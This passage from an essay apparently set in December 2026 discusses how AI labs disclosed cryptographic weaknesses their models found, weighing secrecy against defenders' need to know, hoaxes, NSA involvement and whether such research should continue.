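The case for secrecy is much stronger for the December findings, because they concern systems in use. Before anyone had announced them, the cryptographer Yu Yu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told Nature that a company with a practical attack should "tell the world that such an algorithm exists without disclosing the details" (quoted by Tangermann), and then allow a grace period for everyone to move to safe systems.

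Anthropic and OpenAI did most of this in their joint statement. But a grace period is temporary, and the companies gave no date for publishing their methods and did not promise to publish them at all. Yu Yu did not specify whether a warning should name the affected algorithm, and the companies did not name it in theirs.

The main argument for withholding the name is that publishing it would tell attackers where to look. After Kaminsky's announcement, a skilled person needed 13 days to find a flaw in a known system. In 2026, someone with a strong AI model could set many agents to work on a named target, and users of that target might need years to replace it. Even a warning that leaves out the name encourages people to search. Yu Yu accepts that risk because people who hear no warning will not move to another system.

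Keeping the weak method's name secret also hurts defenders. For example, a company might use three old methods, only one of which is weak, and need a year to replace each. If it knows which one is weak, it can remove the danger in one year. Otherwise, doing so will take two years on average and could take three. Following the official advice to replace all the old methods also removes the danger eventually, but with up to two more years of exposure.

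Vague warnings are also hard to act on. *Breaking crypto* (Grossman, 2026) cited the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda, who read the NSA's advisory to mean that some methods in use were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". A broken method calls for much more urgent action than a weakened one, but even an expert could not tell from the advisory which applied.

Bitcoin owners had the same problem on 5 December. The companies had given them some reassurance, but had not told them whether the elliptic-curve mathematics that protects their coins was affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

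Hoaxes spread easily in these conditions. According to Zvi, the investor Martin Shkreli claimed on 4 December that there was a proof of P = BQP, and OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it outright. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including factoring. Chen's denial ended that hoax, but if a lab denies every false claim, its first refusal to comment will reveal that a claim is true. This is why intelligence agencies often refuse to confirm or deny anything.

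A company can also reveal a secret through its actions. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. The announcement does not show that the curve is affected, because a large quantum computer would break it anyway. But any company that knows which method is weak must either replace it first, which outsiders may notice, or leave its users exposed for longer.

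### Who gets to know

The Rupture Brief warned that knowledge of where cryptography fails was becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. The public has to trust these few people's judgment of the danger.

Soghoian wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, and wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. The NSA's two jobs can conflict, since it may want to use the same weakness against foreign targets that it ought to help Americans repair. US agencies have a procedure for weighing such conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian considers it biased. In this case the NSA did tell people to move, which makes the weaknesses less useful to its own spies, but it chose how much to tell them.

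No panel like the one that assessed the lattice papers has published a review of the weaknesses in working systems. A few trusted outsiders could examine the weaknesses in secret and report only whether they agree that there is no immediate threat and that the new standards are unaffected. An attacker would learn nothing new from their report, and the public would no longer have to rely entirely on the companies and governments involved.

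The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked the labs to report which systems had resisted attack, which would also help people choose replacements. But such reports can reveal the name of a weak system that is meant to stay secret. If a lab tested ten widely used methods and published the nine that held up, it would reveal the tenth. The labs could avoid this by reporting only on the post-quantum methods that people are supposed to adopt. The joint statement gave the result for NIST's standards but not the amount of testing behind it.

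### Whether the labs should keep looking

Some critics objected to the research itself. Substack writer Graham Lovelace complained that the companies had never asked "Should we be doing this?" and that everyone else now had to deal with the consequences. The burden does fall largely on others, because banks and governments must rush a migration whose timing they did not choose. But the weaknesses existed before the research, and leaving them unexamined would have protected people only if nobody else found them.

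The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, made the opposite case on 4 December. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential but distinguishes it from slowing down discovery. She argues that cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that slowing legitimate research in one country or a handful of labs would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She declares in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

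Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument the next day in defense of testing their models. It supports their decision to look for weaknesses, but it is harder to reconcile with keeping the methods secret for the long term. She had welcomed closer coordination with cryptography researchers as well as security agencies, whereas the companies described working only with the government on these findings.

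The NSA soon went beyond controlling what the labs published. By 7 December, according to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites, it had shut down AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the agency's effort to "a secret regulatory regime".

A short pause could be sensible if a lab needed time to secure a model that can find such attacks, since anyone who stole it could use it to find more. Soghoian thinks telling labs to stop is unwise and would not work. A long shutdown would also prevent the labs from testing the post-quantum methods that the NSA is urging everyone to adopt.
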